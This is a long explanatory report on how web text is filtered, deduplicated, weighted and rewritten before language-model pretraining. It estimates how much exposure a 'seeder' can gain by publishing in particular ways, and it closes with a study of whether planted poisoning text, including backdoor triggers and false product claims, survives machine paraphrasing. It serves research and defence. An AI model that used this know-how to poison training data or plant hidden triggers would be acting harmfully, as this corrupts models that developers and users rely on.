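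To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces much of the rating prompt, which builds the score one point at a time. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It earns a second if it covers such a topic superficially or in a disorganised way, and a third if it introduces "key concepts relevant to school curricula". Penedo and colleagues focused the prompt on school-level teaching so that the ratings wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers.

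Nemotron-CC, from NVIDIA, combines three classifiers. Two predict teaching value, as rated by two other language models, and the third is DCLM's. Each classifier sorts the pages into 20 equal buckets, and each page keeps the best of its three results. The top bucket would hold 5% of the pages if the classifiers agreed perfectly and 15% if they never agreed. It holds 12.6% of the tokens. This comparison is rough because pages differ in length, but the classifiers evidently disagree about most of the best pages. A page that does badly under one design can therefore do well under another.

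Dolma 3's fastText classifier follows DCLM's but adds two collections of chatbot conversations to the good examples. In a larger change, *Olmo 3* ranks pages only against others on the same topic, so a film review is compared with other entertainment pages rather than with physics tutorials. The developers set a separate curve for each topic, which determines how often a page appears in training based on its rank. In the example they publish, the curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% several times.

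Strict thresholds suit small experiments better than large training runs. DCLM's score fell from 41.0 to 38.7 when its developers kept the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10%. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tests on 20 tiers of English web text. The best selection grew from the top three tiers at the smallest scale to the top six at the largest, because a longer run uses up a small selection and has to repeat it. Beam's final run was much longer than any of these tests, so its developers kept nine tiers. If other large developers reason the same way, a middling page has better odds of reaching a leading model than DCLM's 10% suggests.

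### The same facts written twice

Here are three facts about honey in a personal post:

> Dad's honey had gone solid again this morning and I nearly threw it out. He laughed at me down the phone. It's only the glucose making crystals, he said, and our kitchen's so cold it was bound to happen fast. I stood the jar in warm water and had it on toast by nine.

And in an explainer:

> Why does honey turn solid? Honey turns solid when its glucose forms crystals. This happens faster in a cold room. Standing the jar in warm water makes the honey liquid again.

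Both passages are too short to pass the usual rules, so they represent longer pages written in the same way. No one has scored them, but the classifiers' designs are a good basis for guessing the scores.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier would almost certainly give the explainer the higher score. A teacher could use the explainer as it stands, while the post mixes the chemistry with a phone call and breakfast. Under the rating prompt, the post might get one point for containing some basic information, but a page needs three to stay in the dataset.

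DCLM's classifier would probably also favour the explainer, for a different reason. Nearly all its good examples consist of a question followed by a direct answer, whereas a family anecdote looks like ordinary web text. The post's casual tone may not count against it much, because explanations on Reddit are casual too.

The gap would probably be smaller under GPT-3's filter. The explainer reads a little like Wikipedia, but the filter's examples of good text also included books, which contain many scenes of people talking in kitchens. The filter would also have let some low-scoring posts through at random.

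Nemotron-CC gives each page the best of three classifiers' results, so the post would need to do well under only one. Dolma 3 would rank the post against other pages about food, many of them recipes and restaurant listings, and the post might well clear the threshold there.

### Whose writing scores badly

The best-known early audit is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Because each school's ZIP code has known income and education levels, they could compare similar writing from different places. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated or more urban areas. Its ratings did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

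This finding is about a filter that rewarded formal prose. Later designs use other examples, but the concern about dialect has lasted. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that classifiers may remove good text in dialects, colloquial language and the speech of particular social groups.

Penedo and colleagues provide indirect evidence that FineWeb-Edu has this effect. They trained matching models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured how well each predicted text from different sources. The FineWeb model did better on tweets in African American English, Reddit and 4chan, while the FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The most likely reason is that the classifier had removed much of the informal writing. The classifier also reduced the share of pages about business,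 entertainment and travel, and raised the share about education and history.

A small study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, separates style from subject. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and average scores from the two Nemotron-CC classifiers that predict teaching value rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to the usual threshold of 3. That is a large change, given that FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

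Part of the rise in scores may be deserved, although Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat it as a flaw. The rating prompt penalises disorganised writing and irrelevant material, and a rewrite can fix both. They acknowledge that the rewriting model may also have added or lost some facts. Even so, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas they tested, including those where an encyclopedic tone has little to do with a page's value.

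The evidence is thinner for fiction. Rewriting had a large effect on pages about books and literature, but that category presumably includes reviews and publishers' pages as well as stories. A short story doesn't teach school material in the way FineWeb-Edu's prompt rewards, and it doesn't look like the answers to questions that DCLM favours, so it should score poorly under both. Dialogue between characters probably has the same problem. Dolma 3 might score some dialogue higher, since its good examples include conversations, but one side of those conversations is a chatbot answering requests.

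DCLM's classifier favours comments and forum posts and FineWeb-Edu's does not, so one developer's filter could keep an author's forum answers to readers' questions while another's discards them.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier also accepts at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words, so a long essay's score presumably depends on its opening. If an essay starts with a personal story and reaches its argument on the second page, its score could be based only on the story.

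### Quality, or resemblance to tests

Developers usually defend these classifiers by citing test results. Training a model on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Critics reply that the classifiers select pages that look like exam preparation.

Developers use test results to tune the classifiers. The DCLM team used them to choose its examples of good text, and Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance across tests. Su and colleagues continued training a partly trained model on text from each of their 20 buckets in turn, then used the average results on nine tests to group the buckets into five grades.

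*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes how the models' developers mixed test questions into a large body of web pages and compared where different classifiers ranked them. DCLM's classifier ranked them near the top. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, and a page with a leaked test question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data as it was in the crawl (1/0.05).

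Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's own results, however. When its developers removed text that matched MMLU questions and answers from their corpus and trained a new model, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. Removing matches would not rule out the possibility that a corpus full of questions and answers could prepare a model for question-and-answer tests without containing the test questions.

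Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the selected pages resemble the good examples. As they made the selection stricter, their models generally did better on school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, the same models eventually got worse at predicting the good examples themselves, and in some cases did worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. This happens because a page scores highest when it resembles the good examples and is unlike the ordinary web, so a strict threshold favours an unusual part of the good set. They conclude that filtering works largely by removing bad pages.

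They also proposed a stricter definition of quality, under which text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B does. The definition mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words of some documents, but it did not hold when they sorted pages by classifier score. A page could fail this demanding standard and still be worth training on, but the result shows that high-scoring pages are not simply cleaner versions of low-scoring ones.

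Beam provides the strongest evidence that classifier scores can track something like ordinary quality. Its developers chose a small set of pages that were clearly good or clearly bad, including hard cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. They calculated how often each classifier would score a random good page above a random bad one. Guessing would give 50%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so 52% of the time, DCLM's 65% and Beam's 91%. In training experiments, models trained using Beam's classifier also predicted held-out web text better than those trained using DCLM's, a gain equivalent to using 1.35 times the computing power with DCLM's.

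The comparison somewhat favours Beam's classifier, because its developers designed the test set and FineWeb-Edu's classifier was meant only to find educational pages. The result is also in some tension with *DataComp-LM*, which found human judgments of limited value for choosing training text. But DCLM's developers measured success with test questions, while Beam's mainly measured how well models predicted ordinary text and code. The scores in DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are probably best read as predictions of how much a page will help a model on tests, and only loosely as ratings of the writing.

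### How generated text scores

Language models wrote much of the text that DCLM's and Dolma 3's classifiers are trained to recognise as good. OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, and a chatbot wrote at least half of the turns in the conversations that Dolma 3 adds. Text in a chatbot's usual style would therefore probably score well with both classifiers, whoever wrote it.

Most of FineWeb-Edu's good examples are pages written by people, but a language model rated them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents using the same prompt, with three students rating each one. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later version of Llama. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The gap still suggests that the classifier learned some of its generous scoring from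 the rating model.

The rewriting experiment is the clearest case of generated text outscoring human text on the same subject. It doesn't show how a model's original writing would score against a person's, because the rewrites took their facts from human pages. A fair test would have people and models write about the same subjects from scratch, and nobody seems to have published one.

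## Near-duplicate removal and repeated publication

A page that passes every filter may still be one of many copies of the same text. Some copies exist because Common Crawl fetches many pages again in later months, and others because people reprint or plagiarise each other's work. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of translated web pages, began with 169.4 billion documents from 68 snapshots. Keeping one document per web address left 29.6 billion. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports only 111 million different texts among 786 million documents extracted from the German Academic Web.

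Developers remove most of these copies before training. Whether a seeder gains anything by publishing the same text many times depends on how the developers remove duplicates.

### Why developers remove copies

Training repeatedly on the same text wastes computing power. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained small models on data in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens. A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. In the worst case, at around 155 repeats, a model with 344 million weights predicted new text only as well as one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computing power.

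Copies also make a model more likely to recite its training data, which can expose private details or copyrighted passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, the study that did most to establish deduplication, found that models trained without the copies predicted text at least as well as models trained with them. According to *Merlin* (2026), the same study found that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold.

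### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Ten billion documents form about 5 × 10^19 pairs, far too many to compare one by one, so most pipelines use MinHash, a method that finds likely near-duplicates without comparing them all.

The method starts by breaking each document into overlapping sequences of words, which are five words long in FineWeb. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. "The old bridge closes for repairs on Monday morning" contains five sequences. If another page has "Tuesday" in place of "Monday", the two sentences share three sequences out of seven, so s = 3/7, or 0.43. A single change lowers s much less in a long text. Changing ten scattered words in a 1,000-word article gives s = 946/1,046, or 0.90.

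FineWeb's software then does the following:

1. It applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence.
2. It keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the documents have the same smallest number only if they share the sequence that produced it. The chance of this is s.
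3. It repeats the process with 112 different hash functions, so that each document ends up with 112 numbers.
4. It divides the numbers into 14 bands of 8 and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band.

With b bands of r hashes each, one band agrees with probability s^r, so

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For s = 0.5, FineWeb's settings give 1 − (1 − 0.5^8)^14, or about 5%. For s = 0.75 they give 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or about 77%. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 450 bands of 20, which separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply:

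| Similarity | Match in FineWeb | Match in RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

Penedo and colleagues decided that the sharper cut-off was not worth computing 9,000 hashes per sequence instead of 112.

The software then groups matching documents into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster, chosen at random, so it could keep only one of several successive drafts of an essay. Some developers check the matches more closely. Beam's software counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other, although *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that the method wrongly removes some documents in exchange for speed.

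### Mirrors, light edits and paraphrases

Many pipelines remove exact copies before they run MinHash, because exact matching takes less compute. They compute one hash for the whole extracted text and discard any later document with the same hash. In *Olmo 3*, this step removed 67% of the 38.7 billion documents that had passed the filters, and MinHash then removed 23% of the rest. Exact matching would also have caught most of the blogger's tarpit pages, but it misses copies with even small differences. RefinedGAW hashes the text as it comes from the extractor, so a copy with one extra space counts as new.

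Other methods look for repeated passages inside documents. *CCNet* (2019) removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text in a snapshot and included menus and cookie warnings. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a search for identical stretches of at least 50 tokens. *Olmo 3* describes removing repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, while keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text. If a company puts the same long description of itself at the bottom of every press release, this step can delete the description and leave the rest of the release.

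Meaning-based removal compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *CuratorKIT* (2026) includes it in a set of tools for preparing fine-tuning data. The published pipelines for FineWeb, Olmo 3 and Beam compare wording instead. Chudnovsky and colleagues note that paraphrased templates and pages with the same meaning remain even in heavily cleaned corpora.

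The table shows what one would expect each method to catch, given how it works.

| Kind of copy | Exact match | MinHash | Repeated passages | Meaning-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror of a whole site | Yes, if the extracted text is identical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Syndicated article with a different header and footer | No | Usually | The shared passages | Yes |
| Lightly edited copy | No | Usually | Long unedited passages | Yes |
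| Full paraphrase | No | No | No | Often |
| Translation | No | No | No | Only if the model handles both languages |

Even meaning-based removal would miss translations in a pipeline that compares documents only with others in the same language, as *FineWeb2* does.

### One copy per snapshot or one copy overall

Developers also have to decide which documents to compare. FineWeb compares documents only within a snapshot. If Common Crawl captured an unchanged page in 30 snapshots, FineWeb can contain it 30 times. Global removal compares documents across all snapshots and leaves one copy.

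Penedo and colleagues tried global removal first. They started with the newest of their 96 snapshots and worked backwards, deleting anything that matched a document they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of those tokens scored little better than one trained on data with no duplicates removed.

To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that global removal had kept and another on text it had deleted, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

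The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. Later crawls captured a useful article from 2013 again, so the software deleted the 2013 copy as a duplicate. A spam page that soon vanished had no later copy, so its 2013 copy stayed in the dataset. Across the whole corpus, global removal leaves one copy of each, even though the article may have appeared in dozens of snapshots.

Removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better test scores. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands, and that removing them from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. The effect of deduplicating within each snapshot is still visible in FineWeb-Edu, where the AI company Zyphra counted the remaining duplicates and found that the number of clusters dropped sharply at around 100 copies,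 close to the number of snapshots.

*InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) describes removing duplicates within each snapshot, then between neighbouring snapshots, and finally keeping only the newest version of the page at each address. The first two steps cut 9.5 billion documents to 5.4 billion, and the last left 3.9 billion.

Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled copy, which helps an author who has corrected a few mistakes but could also replace the author's page with a later reprint that leaves out their name. The same rule shifts a corpus toward recent crawls. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained after it was applied.

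### Repeating pages that have many copies

If good pages are copied more often, a developer can use the number of copies to decide which pages to repeat. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether copied pages are better in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM's corpus in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

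| Selection | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Random documents from the corpus as it stood | 44.4 |
| Random documents after global duplicate removal | 41.7 |
| Only documents with at least seven copies, one copy of each | 45.8 |
| Whole groups of copies, kept or dropped together | 34.1 |

The number of copies helped identify which pages to include, but training on a selection full of copies produced the worst model. DCLM's strict filters had already removed most of the web, so the result may not hold for less filtered text.

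LLM360's *TxT360* (2024) applied this idea on a large scale. LLM360 kept one copy of each document from 99 snapshots and 14 other collections, then repeated many pages to build a corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. LLM360 found this corpus better than FineWeb on several measures. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained with the same approach. Web pages with 2 to 5 copies get a weight of 3, those with up to 100 copies get 5, those with up to 1,000 get 8, and those with more get 10. A thousandfold increase in copies therefore raises the weight at most tenfold.

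The top weight is hard to justify because, according to *K2-V2*, clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain standard text such as disclaimers and terms of service. These clusters make up only about 0.01% of the training mix, though, so the mistake probably does little harm.

*FineWeb2* instead bases each page's weight on how often its quality filters rejected pages with the same number of copies. In French and most other languages checked, the filters rejected pages with no copies and the most heavily copied pages at above-average rates. These pages therefore get a weight of 1, while pages with the number of copies that had the lowest rejection rate get a weight of 10. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, raises the weight with the number of copies but caps it for very large clusters.

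*Olmo 3* also treats the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but it discards that number and repeats pages according to their classifier scores.

### What repeated publication gains

Suppose a crawler captures an essay twelve times, and every capture passes the filters. The table shows roughly how many times the essay would appear in training if MinHash caught every copy, not counting any later repetition for other reasons.

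| Pipeline | One page captured in twelve snapshots | Twelve sites with the same text, captured in one snapshot | Twelve essays making the same point in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Olmo 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| K2-V2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| FineWeb2 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | At least 12 |

Keeping a page online for years gets more copies of it into FineWeb than putting it on many sites at once. This may have helped RT, since Common Crawl had archived at least 17 copies of the article that Llama completed almost word for word, but Meta's rules for removing duplicates may have differed from FineWeb's.

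Publishing on several sites can help even if the developer keeps only one copy, because it gives crawlers more chances to find the text. If each page independently has a 5% chance of being captured in each crawl, text published on twelve sites has a 46% chance of being captured at least once in a single crawl, the same chance that a single page has over twelve crawls. Once one copy has been captured, further copies add little if the developer removes duplicates across the whole dataset.

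### Repetition and memorisation

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how repetition affects a model. The researchers added book passages, invented biographies and test questions to training data, repeating each item up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item. For Wikipedia passages, 4 copies had a detectable effect on an 8-billion-weight model's predictions, but verbatim recall increased only from 16 copies.

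The same number of copies had less effect when the researchers trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a fixed number of copies should have even less effect on them, although larger models memorise more easily. When the added text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. The model memorised text added in the last quarter more strongly than text spread over the whole run.

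According to *Merlin*, earlier research found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 increases it about as much as going from 1 to 10.

Near-duplicates that escape removal can still reinforce each other. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on books containing planted passages of about 100 tokens, then measured how often its predictions could be used to tell a passage it had been trained on from one it had not. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 59% after one copy and 90% after ten identical copies. It was still 87% when the copies differed from the original by four tokens each, and 68% when they differed by 32. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that in a later version of the research, changing 10%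 of the text left 60% to 80% of the effect on memorisation.

Full paraphrases may teach facts better than exact copies do. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of the invented biographies. With many repeats, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on identical text. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the original questions.

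## Source weights, repeated passes and machine rewriting

Much of the repetition in a modern corpus is deliberate. After removing duplicates, developers decide what share of the training text should come from each source. They may repeat one source several times and use only part of another. A few projects, such as K2-V2, base the number of repeats on how many copies of a page there were before duplicates were removed, but most base it on the source and the page's quality score.

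### How shares become passes

One pass means that the model trains once on everything in a source. The number of passes is

passes = share of the mixture × total training tokens / tokens in the source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an early example. OpenAI had 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens in all and took 60% of them from Common Crawl, which makes 0.60 × 300/410 = 0.44 passes. More than half of the filtered text therefore went unused. (Baack's figure of more than 80% for GPT-3 evidently describes the text before weighting.)

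OpenAI drew 22% of the training mixture from WebText2, a collection of only 19 billion tokens. The paper reports that training made 2.9 passes over it, but its other figures imply about 3.5. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), WebText2 consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's points). OpenAI took the karma as a sign that people found the page interesting or useful. A page with one such link appeared in training six or seven times as often as the average page from the crawl.

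Meta trained its first Llama model on about two passes over Wikipedia and books and about one over most other sources, according to *LLaMA* (2023). *Dolma* (2024) lists crawled web pages as 82% of the training mixture. GitHub, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, the preprint server arXiv 2.5%, and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange 2%.

*Olmo 3* has one of the most fully documented current recipes. The numbers of passes below are the tokens used in the main stage of training divided by the tokens available.

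| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of the mixture | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| GitHub code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The web average hides large differences, because the quality curves repeat the best pages on each topic up to seven times.

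Olmo 3's developers chose the shares by experiment. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and fitted equations that predicted test results from the shares. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results, without repeating any part of the data more than about four to seven times. This mixture greatly increased the share of web pages on science, mathematics and software, so a page on one of these subjects is more likely to be used in training than an equally good page on travel.

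Developers disagree most about Wikipedia:

| Model | Passes over English Wikipedia | Passes over crawled web text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2 to 3 | 0.44 |
| Llama 1 (2023) | About 2 | About 1 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.68 | 0.55 on average |
| Soofi S (2026) | 5, then 2 more in a late stage | 3, 1 or 0, depending on quality |
| UltraBERT (2026) | 2.33 | 1.17 |

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents the training data of Soofi S, a German and English model, source by source. The model's developers took most of their web text from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC datasets, which are sorted into quality grades. They planned three passes over the high grade, one over the medium-high grade and none over the two largest medium-grade sets, which together hold 4.2 trillion tokens. A page can therefore pass every filter and appear in a published dataset, yet have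 no effect on a model trained from that dataset.

Kaiyuan-2B's developers also repeated data heavily, making at least 6.5 passes over English Wikipedia, according to *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025). By contrast, *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose sources were weighted in proportion to their size, with 0.89 passes over each. No document repeats within a source, but the developers combined DCLM with FineWeb-Edu without removing the overlap, so a page in both could still appear twice.

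### The late stage

Many developers change the mixture near the end of training, a stage they call midtraining or annealing. They switch to a smaller set of text with higher average quality, and they usually reduce how much each batch changes the model's weights. NVIDIA made the switch after about 75% of the tokens in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and 80% in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). In Ultra, the share of web text, including machine-written versions of web pages, fell from about 49% to 38%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) names Wikipedia as an example of the high-quality text that dominates the late stage, and Wikipedia's share of that model's mixture rose from 0.6% to 1.3%.

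Very little ordinary web text reaches the late stage of training. For Olmo 3's late stage, the developers used about 18 million of the 965 million high-scoring web pages available, or 2%. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained with four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, then on a late mixture that contained only 2% general web pages in their original wording.

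Text in the late stage probably has more effect per pass, as the *Hubble* experiments on memorisation suggest. NVIDIA's developers added questions generated from Wikipedia to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run, and the model's score on a test of factual knowledge rose from 40% to 50%. *UltraBERT* (2026), however, reports that changing the mixture between stages barely affected results, though its model is an encoder, which analyses text instead of writing it.

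### One article against a hundred pages

These numbers make it possible to estimate how often a model will train on a seeder's text:

expected exposure = documents × inclusion probability × passes

Suppose one seeder contributes to a Wikipedia article and another publishes a hundred different English pages on ordinary websites. If the developer's copy of Wikipedia contains the article, the article's inclusion probability is 1.

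If each of the 100 web pages has a 5% chance of capture in each crawl, it has a 46% chance of being captured at least once in a year. Olmo 3's rules and language filter kept 15.4% of all crawled pages, and about 41% of crawled pages are in English, so roughly 38% of English pages passed. On these assumptions, about 17 pages (100 × 0.46 × 0.38) are available for the mixture. With a 1% chance of capture in each crawl, the number falls to about 4.

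| Recipe | One Wikipedia article | 100 pages, 5% capture per crawl | 100 pages, 1% capture per crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main stage | 0.7 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Soofi S | 7 | 12 | 3 |

The Wikipedia article is worth between 60 and 230 web pages under the Soofi S recipe, and between 7 and 30 under Olmo 3's. The Soofi S figures use the planned passes, Olmo 3's filter rate, and an average of 0.71 passes over the three grades in one Nemotron-CC release.

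A seeder can't know in advance which recipe will apply. A page's exposure can also differ widely from the average, since Soofi S trains three times on a high-grade page and never on most medium-grade ones. Exposure also depends on when the text was written. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so an article written after that gets no exposure through this source, although Common Crawl may have captured the article's web page.

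### Curated sources that outsiders can contribute to

Wikipedia's content rules keep out most of what seeders want to publish, but developers now generate new training text from the facts that qualify, as well as repeating the articles themselves. Soofi S was trained on SYNTH, a dataset of over 41 billion words that the company Pleias and its partners generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 700,000 words per article. In one phase, the training plan allotted 120 billion tokens to the English part of SYNTH and 50 billion to English Wikipedia itself. A correction to one of those 58,698 articles could therefore matter far more than a correction to an article outside the set, but only if it was in place when Pleias copied the text.

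Anyone can register on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but users vote answers up or down and can close questions that don't fit. Developers have trained on it since the first Llama model, usually as a small source. UltraBERT's developers made 2.33 passes over it, which amounted to 0.2% of training. Reddit also relies on votes, along with volunteer moderators in each community. Olmo 3's developers selected academic communities there and had a language model turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the late stage of training.

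Anyone can publish code on GitHub without review, so checks happen later, when training data is selected. Llama 1's developers accepted only code under three permissive licences, and Olmo 3's developers used a collection filtered for educational value. The tests on Poison Fountain showed that such checks let through a lot of defective code. GitHub is less promising for prose. When Olmo 3's developers optimised the mixture of programming languages, they gave more weight to Python and less to Markdown, the format of most documentation on the site. NVIDIA's latest collection of GitHub code runs to September 2025, so training data from GitHub can be quite recent.

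Moderators at the preprint server arXiv check that a paper is on topic and scholarly in form, but they don't referee it. New authors usually need an endorsement from an established one. Olmo 3's arXiv collection stops in April 2023, so newer papers had to come in through its much larger set of academic PDFs. The Allen Institute collected that set with its own crawler, which started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million documents up to December 2024.

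Public-domain and openly licensed collections select text mainly by copyright status. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes one of these, the Common Pile, as containing 8 terabytes of such text. Its predecessor, the Pile, drew criticism for including pirated books. An author can make an essay eligible for collections like the Common Pile by releasing it under an open licence, but someone still has to find and choose it.

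Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and developers rely heavily on the datasets there. *NeoMME* (2026) lists 58 text datasets, each with a link to its Hugging Face page. Most are large releases by well-known groups, but developers also use smaller ones. NVIDIA generated legal questions from a Hugging Face user's collection of terms of service and from another on Kaggle, a similar site.

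An uploaded dataset gets into training only if a developer decides to use it. Olmo 3's developers usually tested a candidate dataset for the late stage of training by training briefly on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with training on web text alone. A personal archive of essays is far too small for that test and would be unlikely to raise the model's scores. Nobody seems to have measured what share of uploaded datasets reaches a pretraining corpus.

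### Licensed text

Developers also buy text instead of crawling it. The best-documented example is the Genios archive in Soofi S, which holds 193 million articles that 916 German newspapers and trade publications printed between 2010 and 2025. The developers planned two passes over the archive in the main training phase, where it would make up 1.3% of the mixture, and left it out of the late stage. A seeder who persuaded an editor at a regional German daily to print an opinion piece could therefore have reached the model twice, even if the newspaper blocked every AI crawler.

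The larger deals are much less transparent. In 2024 Reddit agreed to supply its content to Google and OpenAI, and the newspaper publisher News Corp made an agreement with OpenAI. The companies have disclosed little about how they use the text, so outsiders can't tell how much goes into pretraining and how much into retrieval. Reddit's deals could matter most to ordinary seeders, because anyone can post on Reddit.

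Wikimedia Enterprise customers pay for faster and more convenient delivery of text that is free to everyone, so the service gives contributors no new way to get their text into training data.

### Rewriting pages before training

Developers of the largest models are running short of good web text, and some respond by having a language model rewrite crawled pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares two common forms of rewriting. Developers prompt the model either to write clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's or to present the same information as a conversation of questions and answers. They then add the new versions to the training mixture, usually alongside original pages.

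Some training mixtures already contain more rewritten text than original web text. In the main phase of Soofi S, synthetic web text, most of it rephrased pages, made up 30% of the mixture and original pages 20%. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the figures were 32% and 19%. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens, which is larger than all the filtered crawl text that OpenAI had for GPT-3.

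Rewriting can also rescue pages that a quality classifier would reject. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports almost no relationship between the quality of a page and the quality of its rewritten version. In its best mixtures, about 82% of the added documents came from pages that filtering would normally exclude. Models trained on those mixtures did at least as well as models trained on twice as many good original pages.

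But not all rewriting helps. Olmo 3's developers tested five kinds of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC and kept only the questions and answers, because the other four did worse than natural text. They used rewritten pages only in the late stage.

### What survives a rewrite

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives machine rewriting. They took pages that had passed all the quality filters, inserted text from four known poisoning attacks, and split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Some of the attacks depend on a trigger, a meaningless string meant to set off the bad behaviour later.

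| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | Its content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

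The paraphrasing removed almost everything that depended on exact characters and kept about two-thirds of the ordinary claims, as one would expect from software told to preserve meaning. Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against hidden triggers but a poor one against false statements, since the prompt includes no instruction to check whether claims are true.

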